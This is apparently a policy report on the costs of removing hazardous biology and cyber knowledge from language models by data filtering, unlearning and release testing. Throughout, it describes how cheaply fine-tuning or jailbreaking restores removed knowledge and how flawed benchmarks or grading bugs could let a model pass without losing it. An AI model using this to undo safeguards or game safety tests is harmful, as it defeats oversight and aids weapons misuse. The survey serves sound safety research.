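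In this work's best-known result, token filtering caused a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" in medicine for a model with 1.8 billion parameters. The researchers measured the filtered model's loss on medical text, meaning how badly it predicted the text, and estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The slowdown is the filtered model's training compute divided by that estimate. Document filtering caused a slowdown of about 30-fold.

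These ratios can be converted into model sizes. The researchers trained each model on text in proportion to its size, so compute grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A slowdown of 30 therefore means that the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 22 million parameters. The smallest model in the study had 61 million, so the 7,000 figure seems to be an extrapolation.

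The slowdown also doesn't measure how hard the knowledge is to restore. Someone who wants a medical model would fine-tune the filtered one on medical text, which is far cheaper than training it again with 7,000 times the compute.

The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. When asked common health questions, models trained with token filtering gave answers about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. Document filtering had a weaker effect. The researchers say that running their token classifiers adds a small fraction of the cost of pretraining. Developers must also change their training program to skip tokens, which is a modest job if they already maintain one.

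### Viral proteins

The experiments on protein language models cover the widest range of sizes under matched conditions. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, researchers from the AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere trained models of five sizes on about 315 billion tokens each. Their widest filter removed 4.8% of the database entries. The study doesn't report what the filtering cost, but the entries are already labelled by organism, so most of the work is sorting them.

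On non-viral proteins, the filtered models' loss was within 0.008 of the unfiltered models' loss at every size. The two largest filtered models were also slightly better at predicting which parts of these proteins touch each other.

Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models. In one test, the models predicted how mutations would affect a protein, and the researchers compared the predictions with laboratory measurements. For viral proteins, going from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the correlation with the measurements by 0.196 in unfiltered models but only 0.071 in filtered ones. For non-viral proteins, the two gains were almost identical, at 0.232 and 0.231.

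The losses varied widely by virus family, which the averages don't show. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for roughly three-quarters of the 3-billion-parameter model's lost ability to predict viral sequences. In the mutation test, its correlation fell by 0.342 for retroviruses and by 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. The unfiltered models did best on retroviruses, so their scores there had the most room to fall. A developer that removed every viral protein would have complied with a strict filtering rule, but its model would still predict influenza mutations about as well as an unfiltered one.

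### The price of reversal

Fine-tuning the 3-billion-parameter protein model on the sequences filtered out of its training data restored its performance. This took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 and cost $47 to $79. By the usual formula for estimating compute, the fine-tuning used less than 0.5% of the compute used to train the model. Anyone can download the sequences. The restored models became slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but not by enough to deter anyone.

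Scale AI, a company that labels data and tests models, warns of a similar weakness in Evo 2, an open-weight genome model whose makers filtered its training data to remove viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi. Researchers at Scale AI and several partner organisations found that harmful knowledge may persist inside such models and that common techniques can recover it.

The protein study also puts the cost of reversing the safeguard in the language models that O'Brien and colleagues filtered at under $100. The estimate starts from the 17 hours that the fine-tuning attacks took on two H200 processors. Spread over four runs, that is close to 10 processor-hours each, or about $50 at $5 an hour. This is consistent with the compute required, since training 6.86 billion parameters on 305 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, or a little over six hours on one H100 at the speed of the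 original pretraining.

What those hours achieved is less certain. The protein researchers treat 10,000 steps as the most needed to recover the lost performance, and O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as still resistant up to that point. In a press release from the University of Oxford (2025), Stephen Casper went further and said that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". He and his colleagues are more cautious in their paper, where they concede that 305 million tokens is not much fine-tuning, and that someone able to run 100 steps could run a few thousand more at very little cost.

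O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle may be the cost of collecting suitable documents, which the WMDP project had already covered for them. They wrote this before the protein study appeared, so they weren't responding to the $100 estimate, but their point is still relevant to it. The protein study makes the same reservation about its estimate for the language model, and adds that some would-be attackers may not know how to fine-tune one.

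Nobody has tested how good the documents need to be, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. They also leave open how the effort of collecting hazardous text relates to the text's effect in fine-tuning. The data argument is therefore plausible for unpublished laboratory know-how, weaker for anything found in ordinary journals, and doesn't apply to viral proteins.

A filtering run that costs up to $11,500 may produce a safeguard that someone with the right data can undo for about $50. However, the developer pays for filtering only once, and every attacker has to find the data.

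### Training against the removed text

Glarou and Jaggi tried to make reversal harder. Their method, DETER, starts with ordinary document filtering. Then, after every 50 normal training steps, it takes one step that adjusts the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed text.

They trained models of up to 1.03 billion parameters, again using medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They then measured how many tokens of further training on medical papers each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers. Their filter removed 20% of the corpus, far more than the 8.4% of pretraining documents that O'Brien and colleagues removed with their blocklist.

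| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering with DETER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 2.09 million |

At the largest size, DETER required 2.09 million tokens of text, 20 times as much as the 0.10 million that document filtering alone required. Both amounts are small. They equal about 335 and 16 papers of the average length in the WMDP collection, and an H100 running as efficiently as in the protein study would process the larger amount in under 40 seconds.

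Glarou and Jaggi measured loss on medical papers, so these numbers are less alarming than they look next to the 305 million tokens in the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues. Loss can fall as a model picks up the papers' style and vocabulary, well before it can answer questions about their content. O'Brien and colleagues tested answers, on a different subject and with a model nearly seven times as large. In Glarou and Jaggi's longest attacks, the DETER models' loss on medical papers recovered, but they were still worse at medical questions than models with document filtering alone.

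One additional step in every 50 would add about 2% to training compute, or $1,250 on a $62,500 training run, if it processes as much text as a normal step. Glarou and Jaggi don't give a total and leave a fuller account of the extra compute to future work. Memory use also rises, because the program must keep separate running statistics for the two kinds of step. When Glarou and Jaggi used one set for both, the damage to the model's biology knowledge was many times worse.

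The expense of tuning is harder to predict. The researchers reduced the strength of the reverse steps for their largest model, and steps that are too strong damage the model's other abilities. A developer would probably need several small trial runs to find a good setting. It would also have to store the removed documents and train on them, which is awkward if the material is really hazardous.

The filtering did limited damage to the models' other abilities. At 1.03 billion parameters, it raised general loss by 0.01 compared with no filtering. Loss on biology questions rose by 0.59, compared with 0.44 for document filtering alone, so gaining some of the additional protection meant further weakening the models in biology, the useful subject closest to the hazardous material.

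### Knowledge in a removable part

Filtering produces one model with one set of abilities. A developer that wants to give vetted laboratories a version with virology knowledge and everyone else a version without it has to train two models, as Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* points out. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get both versions from a single training run.

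The GRAM method adds a small group of neurons to each layer of the model for every sensitive subject. Training on a virology text updates the virology neurons and mostly leaves the general ones alone. Knowledge of virology therefore accumulates in the virology neurons, which the developer can delete after training. With four sensitive subjects, the developer can choose from 16 combinations of subjects to keep or delete.

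Roland and colleagues tested GRAM on an 800-million-parameter model, with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code as the subjects to remove. Deleting the group of neurons for a subject removed that knowledge nearly as well as filtering did. Fine-tuning on the subject restored the knowledge about as slowly as it did in a filtered model. In further runs with models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM matched filtering at every size and used a fifth of the training compute.

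That fifth is relative to training five separately filtered models. A small developer that plans to publish one filtered model needs only one run in either case, so GRAM would save it nothing and add some engineering work. GRAM would save training if the developer also needed a model with the knowledge intact, such as a version for paying scientific customers or an unfiltered version that a regulator might want for comparison. However, a GRAM model with every group switched on only approximates a model trained in the normal way.

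GRAM also works better than filtering when labels are missing. When the researchers removed the labels from half of the training data, GRAM isolated the sensitive subjects better than filtering did. This could matter to a developer that can't pay experts to label a full set of examples.

A simpler alternative did almost as well in the main tests. The developer trains a filtered model, then fine-tunes a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, on the sensitive subject. It publishes the model and keeps the adapter private. People who fine-tune open models already know adapters, so this may suit a small team better than a new architecture. But adapters interfered with one another when several ran together, while GRAM's groups did not.

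All of this is early work. Roland and colleagues measured how well the models predict text rather than how well they perform practical tasks, and they haven't yet worked out how to turn a GRAM model into an assistant that follows instructions. Anthropic has not used the method in its products and is not sure it will.

### Whether small models gain less

Filtering has a larger effect on larger models. This held in the token-filtering, protein and GRAM experiments, which tested models of up to 1.8 billion, 3 billion and 5 billion parameters respectively. In the protein experiments, the effect grew because unfiltered models improved on the removed subject faster with size than filtered ones did. In the mutation test, filtering made a statistically significant difference only at 650 million parameters and above.

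Roland and colleagues caution that they compared each filtered model with an unfiltered model of the same size. In absolute terms, they note, the larger filtered models are still better at the removed subject, so the result doesn't make small filtered models more dangerous than large ones. The two researchers who tested token filtering found that even 1.8-billion-parameter models did poorly on medical tests when trained on ordinary web text. They had to switch to a more educational corpus so that the models would learn enough medicine to test its removal.

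Reversing the filtering is also cheaper for small models. In the protein study, the 8-million and 35-million-parameter models had recovered by the first check, which implies a cost of about 13 cents or less at the rates used for the largest model. Glarou and Jaggi's results are less clear. The amount of text needed to undo document filtering stayed roughly flat as their models grew, although larger models need more compute to process each token. Adding DETER multiplied the amount of text needed, by a factor that rose from 3 to 20 with model size.

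Label quality also seems to matter more on a small budget. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that a developer can make up for a poor classifier by removing more text, if it has enough pretraining compute. A small developer lacks that compute, and often lacks the experts to build a better classifier.

Filtering is hard to justify for very small general-purpose models, because it takes a larger share of their training compute, removes less hazardous knowledge and is easier to undo. There is a reasonable case for exempting these models, since they contain little that would help anyone build a weapon. The same reasoning is unsafe for specialist models. A protein model with 3 billion parameters is small compared with a chatbot, but it was trained almost entirely on proteins and may be strong in that field.

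The largest model of known size in these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that it was weaker than other open models of that size. Nobody has publicly run such experiments on the much larger and better models that a small developer might adapt.

### When the removed knowledge is the product

The main objection to filtering is that useful science and hazardous knowledge overlap. Removing only text about weapons may change little, because much of what a weapon-maker needs is ordinary biology and chemistry. A filter broad enough to make the model unhelpful to weapon-makers could also make it useless to scientists. Anthropic calls this a deeper open problem for both filtering and GRAM, because some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

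The experiments partly support the objection. Anthropic's filter left ordinary science intact but lowered the score on harmful knowledge by only 2.9 points. Glarou and Jaggi removed a fifth of their corpus, which raised loss on biology questions about a third as much as on medical ones. O'Brien and colleagues got a larger effect with little visible damage on MMLU, but MMLU tests school and university knowledge, so a model can pass its cell biology questions and still be no help to someone designing a viral vector.

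Filtering is even less effective when a model has tools, because a model that can search the literature needs less knowledge of its own. A company that keeps its model weights private can screen questions and answers instead, and may reasonably decide that this protects it better than a filter that makes its product worse.

An open developer doesn't have that choice. O'Brien and colleagues report that other safeguards built into open models have typically failed within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. They add in their plain-language account that most of these safeguards began as techniques for closed models. Filtering may be imperfect, but the alternatives are worse for a developer who intends to publish weights.

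This reply justifies filtering as a way to protect open models, but it doesn't help a small firm whose customers need the removed subject. Such a firm could publish a filtered model and supply the missing papers at the time of use. This would take advantage of filtering's main weakness, which is that a filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar approach for closed models, in which only trusted users can reach databases of sensitive knowledge. The firm could instead keep a virology adapter on its own servers. Both options require running a service and vetting customers, which are ongoing expenses that a developer avoids by only publishing its weights.

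How much a scientific developer loses therefore depends on its field. A group that designs industrial enzymes could use even the widest protein filter with almost no measured loss of performance, but a group that designs vaccines would lose some of the performance it needs. The vaccine group could restore most of that performance for under $80, but a removal requirement would prevent it from publishing the restored model.

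## Unlearning experiments: the option for those who adapt another developer's model

A developer that starts from a downloaded model can no longer filter the pretraining data, so it can only change the model's weights. This is cheap, and a small team can do it in minutes on one rented GPU, but the hazardous knowledge often comes back.

### Representation misdirection

As a language model reads, each of its layers produces a set of numbers for every token, called activations, which the later layers build on. Representation misdirection, or RMU, spoils these activations when the text is hazardous. Li and colleagues published the first version with WMDP in 2024, under the name CUT. It trains the model to minimise a sum of two terms:

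loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss pushes activations on hazardous text towards a chosen target. The retain loss penalises any difference from an untouched copy of the model in the activations on ordinary text. The number α sets the balance between the two losses. Li and colleagues found the target by telling the model that it was a novice at a subject such as bioterrorism, then that it was an expert, and taking the difference between the two sets of activations. RMU uses a random direction instead.

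Li and colleagues calculated the loss at one layer and updated only that layer and the two before it, which saved enough memory to use the method on a model with 34 billion parameters. They removed hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge together from two open chat models. Zephyr-7B fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on WMDP-Bio, where random guessing scores 25%, and from 58.5% to 57.0% on MMLU. Yi-34B fell from 76.3% to 30.9% on WMDP-Bio and lost 3.9 points on MMLU.

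The computing cost is close to nothing. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) applied RMU to Google's Gemma-2-2B in 90 steps of 40 short passages each, or about 0.9 million tokens. That is about one two-millionth of the text Google trained the model on. The computation should take a few minutes at most on an H100.

Data is a bigger constraint, because a developer needs a separate set of text for each subject the model should forget. Li and colleagues, who created the standard method, did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities. If a removal requirement covered chemical weapons, developers who adapt models would therefore have to attempt what Li and colleagues chose not to.

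The choice of retain set also affects the results. Li and colleagues got better results with Wikipedia text than with harmless biology papers, which tended to teach the model the unwanted knowledge again. Lee and colleagues had trouble using Wikipedia text, especially in biology and with methods other than RMU. They suspected that the models were learning to distinguish scientific papers from encyclopedia articles, rather than hazardous biology from everything else. So they had a language model turn both the hazardous and the harmless papers into questions and answers, which left the two sets differing mainly in subject. *SHRED* (2026) describes a method that needs no retain set, but it lowered scores on WMDP's cybersecurity questions by only 3 to 5 points, and the paper treats WMDP as outside the method's scope.

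### Circuit breaking

Circuit breaking also has a two-part objective. One part keeps the activations on harmless examples as they were. The other makes the activations on harmful examples orthogonal to the original ones (pointing in an unrelated direction), so that later layers can't use the information the originals carried. The developer trains small LoRA adapters and leaves the original weights unchanged.

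*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), which introduced the method, reports that training took 150 steps and 20 minutes on a single A100. That would cost $1.33 even at $4 an hour. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) reports needing 500 steps, because the models in that study took longer to reroute without losing their ordinary abilities. At the original speed, 500 steps would take a little over an hour.

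Labour can easily cost more than GPU time. *HARC* (2026) needed circuit breaking only as a baseline, but had to reimplement it from the published description because the original training script no longer worked with current software. Two days of an engineer's time on such work would cost a small firm several hundred times as much as the training run.

O'Brien and colleagues compared circuit breaking with filtering. Before any fine-tuning, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice questions about proxy knowledge and slightly worse when they hid the options. They also tried a version with latent adversarial training, in which each training step includes a four-step search for changes to the activations that elicit the unwanted answers. The two versions performed about equally overall, though the second resisted some hostile prompts better.

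### Training against a simulated attacker

Tamper-resistant training, or TAR, applies the same idea to fine-tuning, the attack that matters most for an open model. It repeatedly fine-tunes the model as an attacker would, then adjusts the original weights to make that attack less effective. Longer simulated attacks require more compute. If each update followed an attack of 50 steps, training would take roughly 50 times as much compute as the same number of ordinary updates.

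O'Brien and colleagues decided against TAR because it was "computationally expensive" and delicate. They also cite two earlier evaluations that found models treated with TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and lost fluency and unrelated abilities. Lee and colleagues tried TAR but, in the time they had, could not find settings that kept the model reasonably useful.

Simpler methods can also be sensitive to their settings. Lee and colleagues tried to make a small model forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. They used gradient difference, which raises the model's loss on text about the skills to be forgotten and lowers it on text about the skills to be kept. The outcome depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights.

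| Learning rate (millionths) | Multiplication and division | Addition and subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 86.8% | 87.5% |
| 7 | 83.3% | 90.8% |
| 8 | 1.5% | 81.5% |
| 20 | 0% | 18.3% |

At a setting of 7, the model lost almost nothing. At 8 it lost nearly everything it was supposed to, and at 20 it also lost most of its ability to add. Each run took ten steps, so repeating it takes little compute, but someone has to run the sweep, test every result and recognise a good one.

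### Why the knowledge comes back

Unlearning can make a model behave as if it lacked some knowledge without removing it. Lee and colleagues showed this with a model of 100 million parameters trained on English and Korean, and another trained on English alone. They trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on text in both languages, until the two gave almost identical output.

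Next they fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps. The bilingual model recovered its Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to match the same predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only one. So the bilingual model recovered faster because of the weights it started with, and no test of its output before fine-tuning would have revealed this difference.

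A similar gap appears in the experiments by Glarou and Jaggi, who compared their method, DETER, with RMU applied to a filtered model. In their largest models, RMU raised loss on medical questions by 4.69, while DETER raised it by 4.09. But undoing RMU took only 0.15 million tokens of medical text, compared with 2.09 million for DETER. Someone who tested only the finished models would therefore have wrongly judged RMU the stronger safeguard.

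In 2024, Li and colleagues tested for hidden knowledge by training simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the answers to WMDP questions from unlearned models' activations. The probes did only slightly better than guessing, and the team took this as a sign that the method did more than hide the information. Later work has not supported that interpretation. O'Brien and colleagues cite nine studies as evidence that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, can undo such safeguards.

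Attacks on the filtered models were estimated to cost about $50 per 10,000 steps. At that rate, 500 steps would cost $2.50, so removing circuit breaking would cost about as much as applying it. The attacker may not need to collect hazardous text, since circuit breaking also failed when the model was fine-tuned on harmless Wikipedia articles.

This is awkward for adapters because they and their customers routinely do harmless fine-tuning. A firm that applies unlearning and then trains the model on legal contracts may undo its own safeguard, so it has to apply unlearning last and repeat it for every new version. After release, the next user's fine-tuning can unintentionally have the same effect. Casper and colleagues note that open models are often modified and redistributed many times, often in different countries, which makes it hard to establish who is accountable for a harm.

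### Distillation into fresh weights

The third model in the Korean experiment suggests a remedy, which is to unlearn first and then distill the result into a new model. The new model, or student, starts from random weights and learns to match the predictions of the unlearned model, or teacher. Since the teacher no longer shows the unwanted knowledge, the student has little chance to pick it up.

Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also devised a partial version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation:

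damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

α controls the amount of damage and β scales the noise. With α at 0 nothing changes, and with both at 1 the student starts from scratch. More damage made the models harder to attack but took more training to repair. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute needed for that retraining.

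That saving may be smaller than it looks, because Lee and colleagues compared numbers of training steps, and a distillation step takes more compute than an ordinary one since the teacher also has to process the text. By the usual estimate, this adds about a third, which would bring the total to between 80% and 107% of the compute for retraining. The method does save labelling, since the developer needs labels for only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

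When the team moved from toy tasks to WMDP, it could not afford the strong settings. It set α to 0.25 and distilled Gemma-2-2B on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the original two trillion. The run took about seven hours on one H200, or $35 at $5 an hour. The treated models resisted fine-tuning better than models given unlearning alone, but lost an average of 4.88 points on MMLU. Other methods offered a similar balance between durability and usefulness. Raising α to 0.6 with the same amount of text cut the model's MMLU score from 55% to 25%, the level expected from random guessing.

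In the toy tasks, repairing that much damage took 20% to 35% of the pretraining text. If Gemma-2-2B needed the same share, a developer adapting it would have to distil on 400 to 700 billion tokens. At the speed of the seven-hour run, this would take 9,300 to 16,300 GPU-hours.

| Method | Compute | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, 90 steps | A few minutes (estimate) | Under $1 |
| Circuit breaking, 150 steps | 20 minutes | $1.33 |
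| Circuit breaking, 500 steps | 67 minutes (estimate) | $4.50 |
| UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, light damage | 7 hours | $35 |
| UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, heavy damage | 9,300–16,300 hours (estimate) | $47,000–$82,000 |

The cost in the last row is extrapolated from models of 100 and 300 million parameters, and better engineering could lower it. But it is in the same range as the $62,500 it would cost to pretrain O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter model. A developer who could afford that could train its own filtered model, though on far less text than Google used.

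Lee and colleagues expect the method to suit large AI companies, which have the compute and the original corpus. It could suit a small developer in one case, where the team already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one that is cheaper to run, as many developers do. Unlearning the large model first would add only a few dollars.

### Claims of cheaper durability in 2026

Several papers from 2026 report unlearning methods that resist fine-tuning and don't require retraining the model. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) describes adding terms to a standard unlearning objective so that later fine-tuning on WMDP papers restores little of the removed knowledge. It reports that the standard method alone was highly vulnerable on Zephyr-7B and that the added terms prevented recovery. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) makes a similar claim for a different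 method. If these results hold up, developers who adapt another developer's model will face a much better trade-off between price and durability.

Developers have reasons to wait before relying on these methods. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* tests only fine-tuning, and lists hostile prompts and quantization as threats that may need other defences. People who download open models often quantize them, which means rounding the weights so that the model fits on a smaller machine. The paper also warns that practitioners may trust unlearning too much. TAR's developers had reported that it withstood most of the attacks they tried, before other researchers found it weaker.

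Making unlearning more durable can also make a model less useful. *SAUL* (2026) compares four methods on Zephyr-7B, all tuned to bring the model's WMDP score close to guessing. Three left its MMLU score at about 54%, while the fourth, designed specifically to resist relearning, left it at 41%. The methods differ in several ways, so resistance to relearning may not explain the whole gap.

Progress on removing hazardous knowledge without reducing general ability has been modest. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports a method that produces lower WMDP scores and slightly higher MMLU scores than RMU on Llama-3-8B and Yi-34B, but both models still did worse on MMLU than before unlearning.

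### Borrowing another model's ignorance

*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant new result for adapters. The paper uses a filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* as the teacher and Zephyr-7B, which contains the hazardous biology knowledge, as the student. Training starts from the student's original weights. The student generates text in response to prompts from the WMDP papers, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's. A second objective trains the student on ordinary instructions so that it remains a useful assistant.

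Shang and colleagues tested durability by fine-tuning the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with no biology in it. The WMDP-Bio scores below are from the version of the test that hides the answer options.

| Model | WMDP-Bio before | WMDP-Bio after | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered teacher | 24.6% | 25.2% | 43.3% | 10.6% | 42.2% |
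| Zephyr-7B with RMU | 28.1% | 36.3% | 57.4% | 32.5% | 56.9% |
| Zephyr-7B distilled from the teacher | 31.3% | 32.0% | 52.8% | 17.9% | 51.4% |

The RMU model initially scored lower on hazardous knowledge, but its score rose 8 points within one pass of training on mathematics problems. The distilled model's score barely changed. However, it had forgotten less to begin with, starting 6 points above chance, and it solved little more than half as many mathematics problems as the RMU model.

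School mathematics is a mild test. In a related experiment, Shang and colleagues transferred a teacher's habit of refusing harmful requests to a student, then fine-tuned the student on mixtures of mathematics and harmful answers. The transferred habit helped when harmful answers made up 10% of the data or less, but at 20% and above the student did no better than a model with ordinary safety training. If the same holds for biology, this kind of distillation would protect a developer who adapts the model against recovering the knowledge by accident, but not against someone who set out to recover it.

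It also needs a suitable teacher. Somebody must already have pretrained a model on data with the subject in question filtered out, and few such models exist.

### Whether an adapter could comply

Whether a developer who adapts another's model can afford to comply depends almost entirely on what the rule tests. If the model only has to score close to guessing on WMDP-Bio on the day of release, the developer can comply for a few dollars of GPU time and some engineering. Such a rule would achieve little, because a low score after unlearning can mean that the knowledge has been suppressed rather than removed, as several papers point out, including *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026). A blunt method can also lower the score by damaging the whole model, as *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* found with two of the methods it tested.

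Suppression still has some value because it stops people who use the model without modifying it, probably the majority. But a removal requirement is meant to stop determined misusers, who are the most likely to spend $2.50 on fine-tuning.

RMU and circuit breaking, as published, would fail a rule that required the low score to persist through several hundred steps of fine-tuning. A developer adapting another's model might pass with one of the 2026 methods, if independent testers confirm the results. Beyond a few thousand steps, the established options are heavy distillation, which costs nearly as much as retraining, and starting from a base model whose original developer filtered the training data.

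For most small developers, a filtered base model is the only realistic choice under a strict rule. It costs nothing extra to download, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't restore the missing knowledge. The developer would still have to filter its own fine-tuning data. For a dollar or two, it could also add circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues found made filtered models more resistant to hostile prompts and to tampering with their activations. Adding RMU looks less worthwhile. In the largest models that Glarou and Jaggi tested, it raised the amount of fine-tuning needed to recover the hazardous knowledge by about half, but the increase in loss on biology questions rose from 0.44 to 1.13.

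This choice means starting from a weaker base model. In the comparison by Shang and colleagues, the filtered teacher averaged 42.2% on general tests, nearly 15 points below Zephyr-7B with RMU. Filtering probably explains little of that gap, because O'Brien and colleagues did not train their models to compete with the best of that size. A developer who adapts existing models can't close the gap alone and must wait for one with a larger budget to filter a competitive model and publish the weights.

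## Release tests: what it costs to show that the knowledge is gone

A developer that filters its training data, or starts from a filtered base model, still has to show that the finished model lacks the hazardous knowledge. The tests range from a few minutes of computing to months of work with human volunteers. The costs below are estimates for a model of about 7 billion parameters, and those in the last two rows depend on assumed hourly rates.

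| Test | What the tester does | Approximate cost | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public question set | Puts about 1,300 multiple-choice questions to the model | Under $1 | Whether the unmodified model recognises the right facts |
| Automated prompting attacks | Repeats the questions with prompts designed to draw out answers | Under $50 | Whether a hostile user gets more without changing the weights |
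| Fine-tuning test | Trains the model on the removed subject, then repeats the questions | $170 | How much training brings the score back |
| Expert red-teaming | Has teams plan a fictional attack with and without a model | $290,000 | Whether the model improves plans on paper |
| Laboratory trial | Has novices attempt laboratory tasks with and without a model | $150,000 in participants' pay alone | Whether the model improves practical work |

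### Question sets and their flaws

Running a 7-billion-parameter model through WMDP-Bio takes minutes on one GPU, and the software is free. Models that reason at length before answering cost more. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes testing a new open-weight model with up to 65,536 tokens per answer and three runs of every test. At those settings, a 200-question test would use at most about 39 million tokens, or about $120 at an assumed price of $3 per million.

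WMDP-Bio is cheap to run, but it gives weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, because the wording of the answer options often reveals the correct one. O'Brien and colleagues gave three language models the options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 55% of the time and the other two slightly more than 50%, compared with 25% for random guessing. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, whereas three independent random guessers would all be right on about 20. Llama probably hadn't memorised the answers, since its training data reportedly ends in December 2023 and WMDP came out in March 2024. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, also because of how the options are worded.

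These shortcuts can change which model looks safer.

| Filter | All questions | The 405 shortcut questions | The other 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Blocklist only | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Blocklist, with a classifier for annealing data | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

If a regulator set a maximum score of 40% on the full test, the model in the second row would pass and the one in the third would fail. On the more reliable questions, the third model scores slightly lower than the second, but the gap is well within chance. The regulator would therefore pass one model and fail another that shows about the same amount of proxy knowledge.

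Grading errors can also lower a score. Reflection AI found that some models copied a stray dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, which made the grading program treat clear answers as missing. The company corrected for this because it did not want to underestimate what the models could do. A developer that needs a low score to comply has no such motive, and the same kind of bug would make it look as if the knowledge had been removed.

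One harder test is the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only for choosing every correct statement and no incorrect one. With four statements, a random guess is right about one time in 15. SecureBio reports that a score of 33% beats the median expert. Reflection AI's model scored 48.5%, but Reflection AI cautions that the score doesn't show whether a model could complete a laboratory workflow or help someone else do so.

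Such tests are usually private. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model from Meta, classes WMDP as public and three of SecureBio's tests as private. Tests are kept private because a model trained on material resembling the questions can score higher than its ability warrants, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out. A small developer can therefore freely download WMDP, which has known flaws, but has to ask for the better tests.

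Another problem is that benchmarks become outdated. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer tell strong models apart, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks. This probably matters less for a small filtered model, which may still fail the easy tasks.

### Attacking the model before someone else does

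Automated prompting attacks simulate a user who wants the knowledge but does not change the model's weights. O'Brien and colleagues tried prompts containing 16 worked examples and prompts that a program had optimised, and repeated each attack three times. They do not report the computing time, but such attacks should need a few GPU-hours at most on a model of this size. The filtered models withstood both kinds of attack better than the unfiltered one.

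For an open-weight model, fine-tuning is the more relevant threat. O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning tests on the WMDP papers took about 17 hours on two H200s. At $5 per GPU-hour, that is $170 for what appears to be a set of four runs. Cost grows with model size, so the same set would cost about $1,700 on a 70-billion-parameter model. A careful tester would also vary the settings, as someone trying to misuse the model would, but ten such sets on the smaller model would still cost less than $2,000.

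It is hard to know when to stop testing. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned for up to 10,000 steps, while the longest runs in the ten earlier studies they list lasted between 8 and 3,000. A safeguard that fails at step 500 would have passed several of the earlier tests, so a developer with little money or a deadline can get a better result by testing less.

Developers rarely test for tampering. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four evaluation practices for open-weight models and looked for them in 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none. Cost may not be the reason, since some of these families come from very large companies.

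Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have tested several open-weight models for biological risk. Steph Guerra, who led the work, told RAND that the models' capabilities were close to those of frontier models. She said removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost", and within reach of many capable actors. The safeguards she describes train a model to refuse certain questions but leave the knowledge in place. Counting refusals in a release test therefore provides very little evidence of whether an open model has lost that knowledge.

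### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI ran a much larger test before it published gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks, then measured the result. They assumed an adversary with strong technical skills, its own data and a seven-figure GPU budget, but unable to train such a model from scratch.

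That is the adversary's assumed budget, and OpenAI has not said what the study cost. O'Brien and colleagues note that the paper also doesn't report the number of training steps or examples. If OpenAI spent $1 million, the study cost nearly 6,000 times as much as the $170 test.

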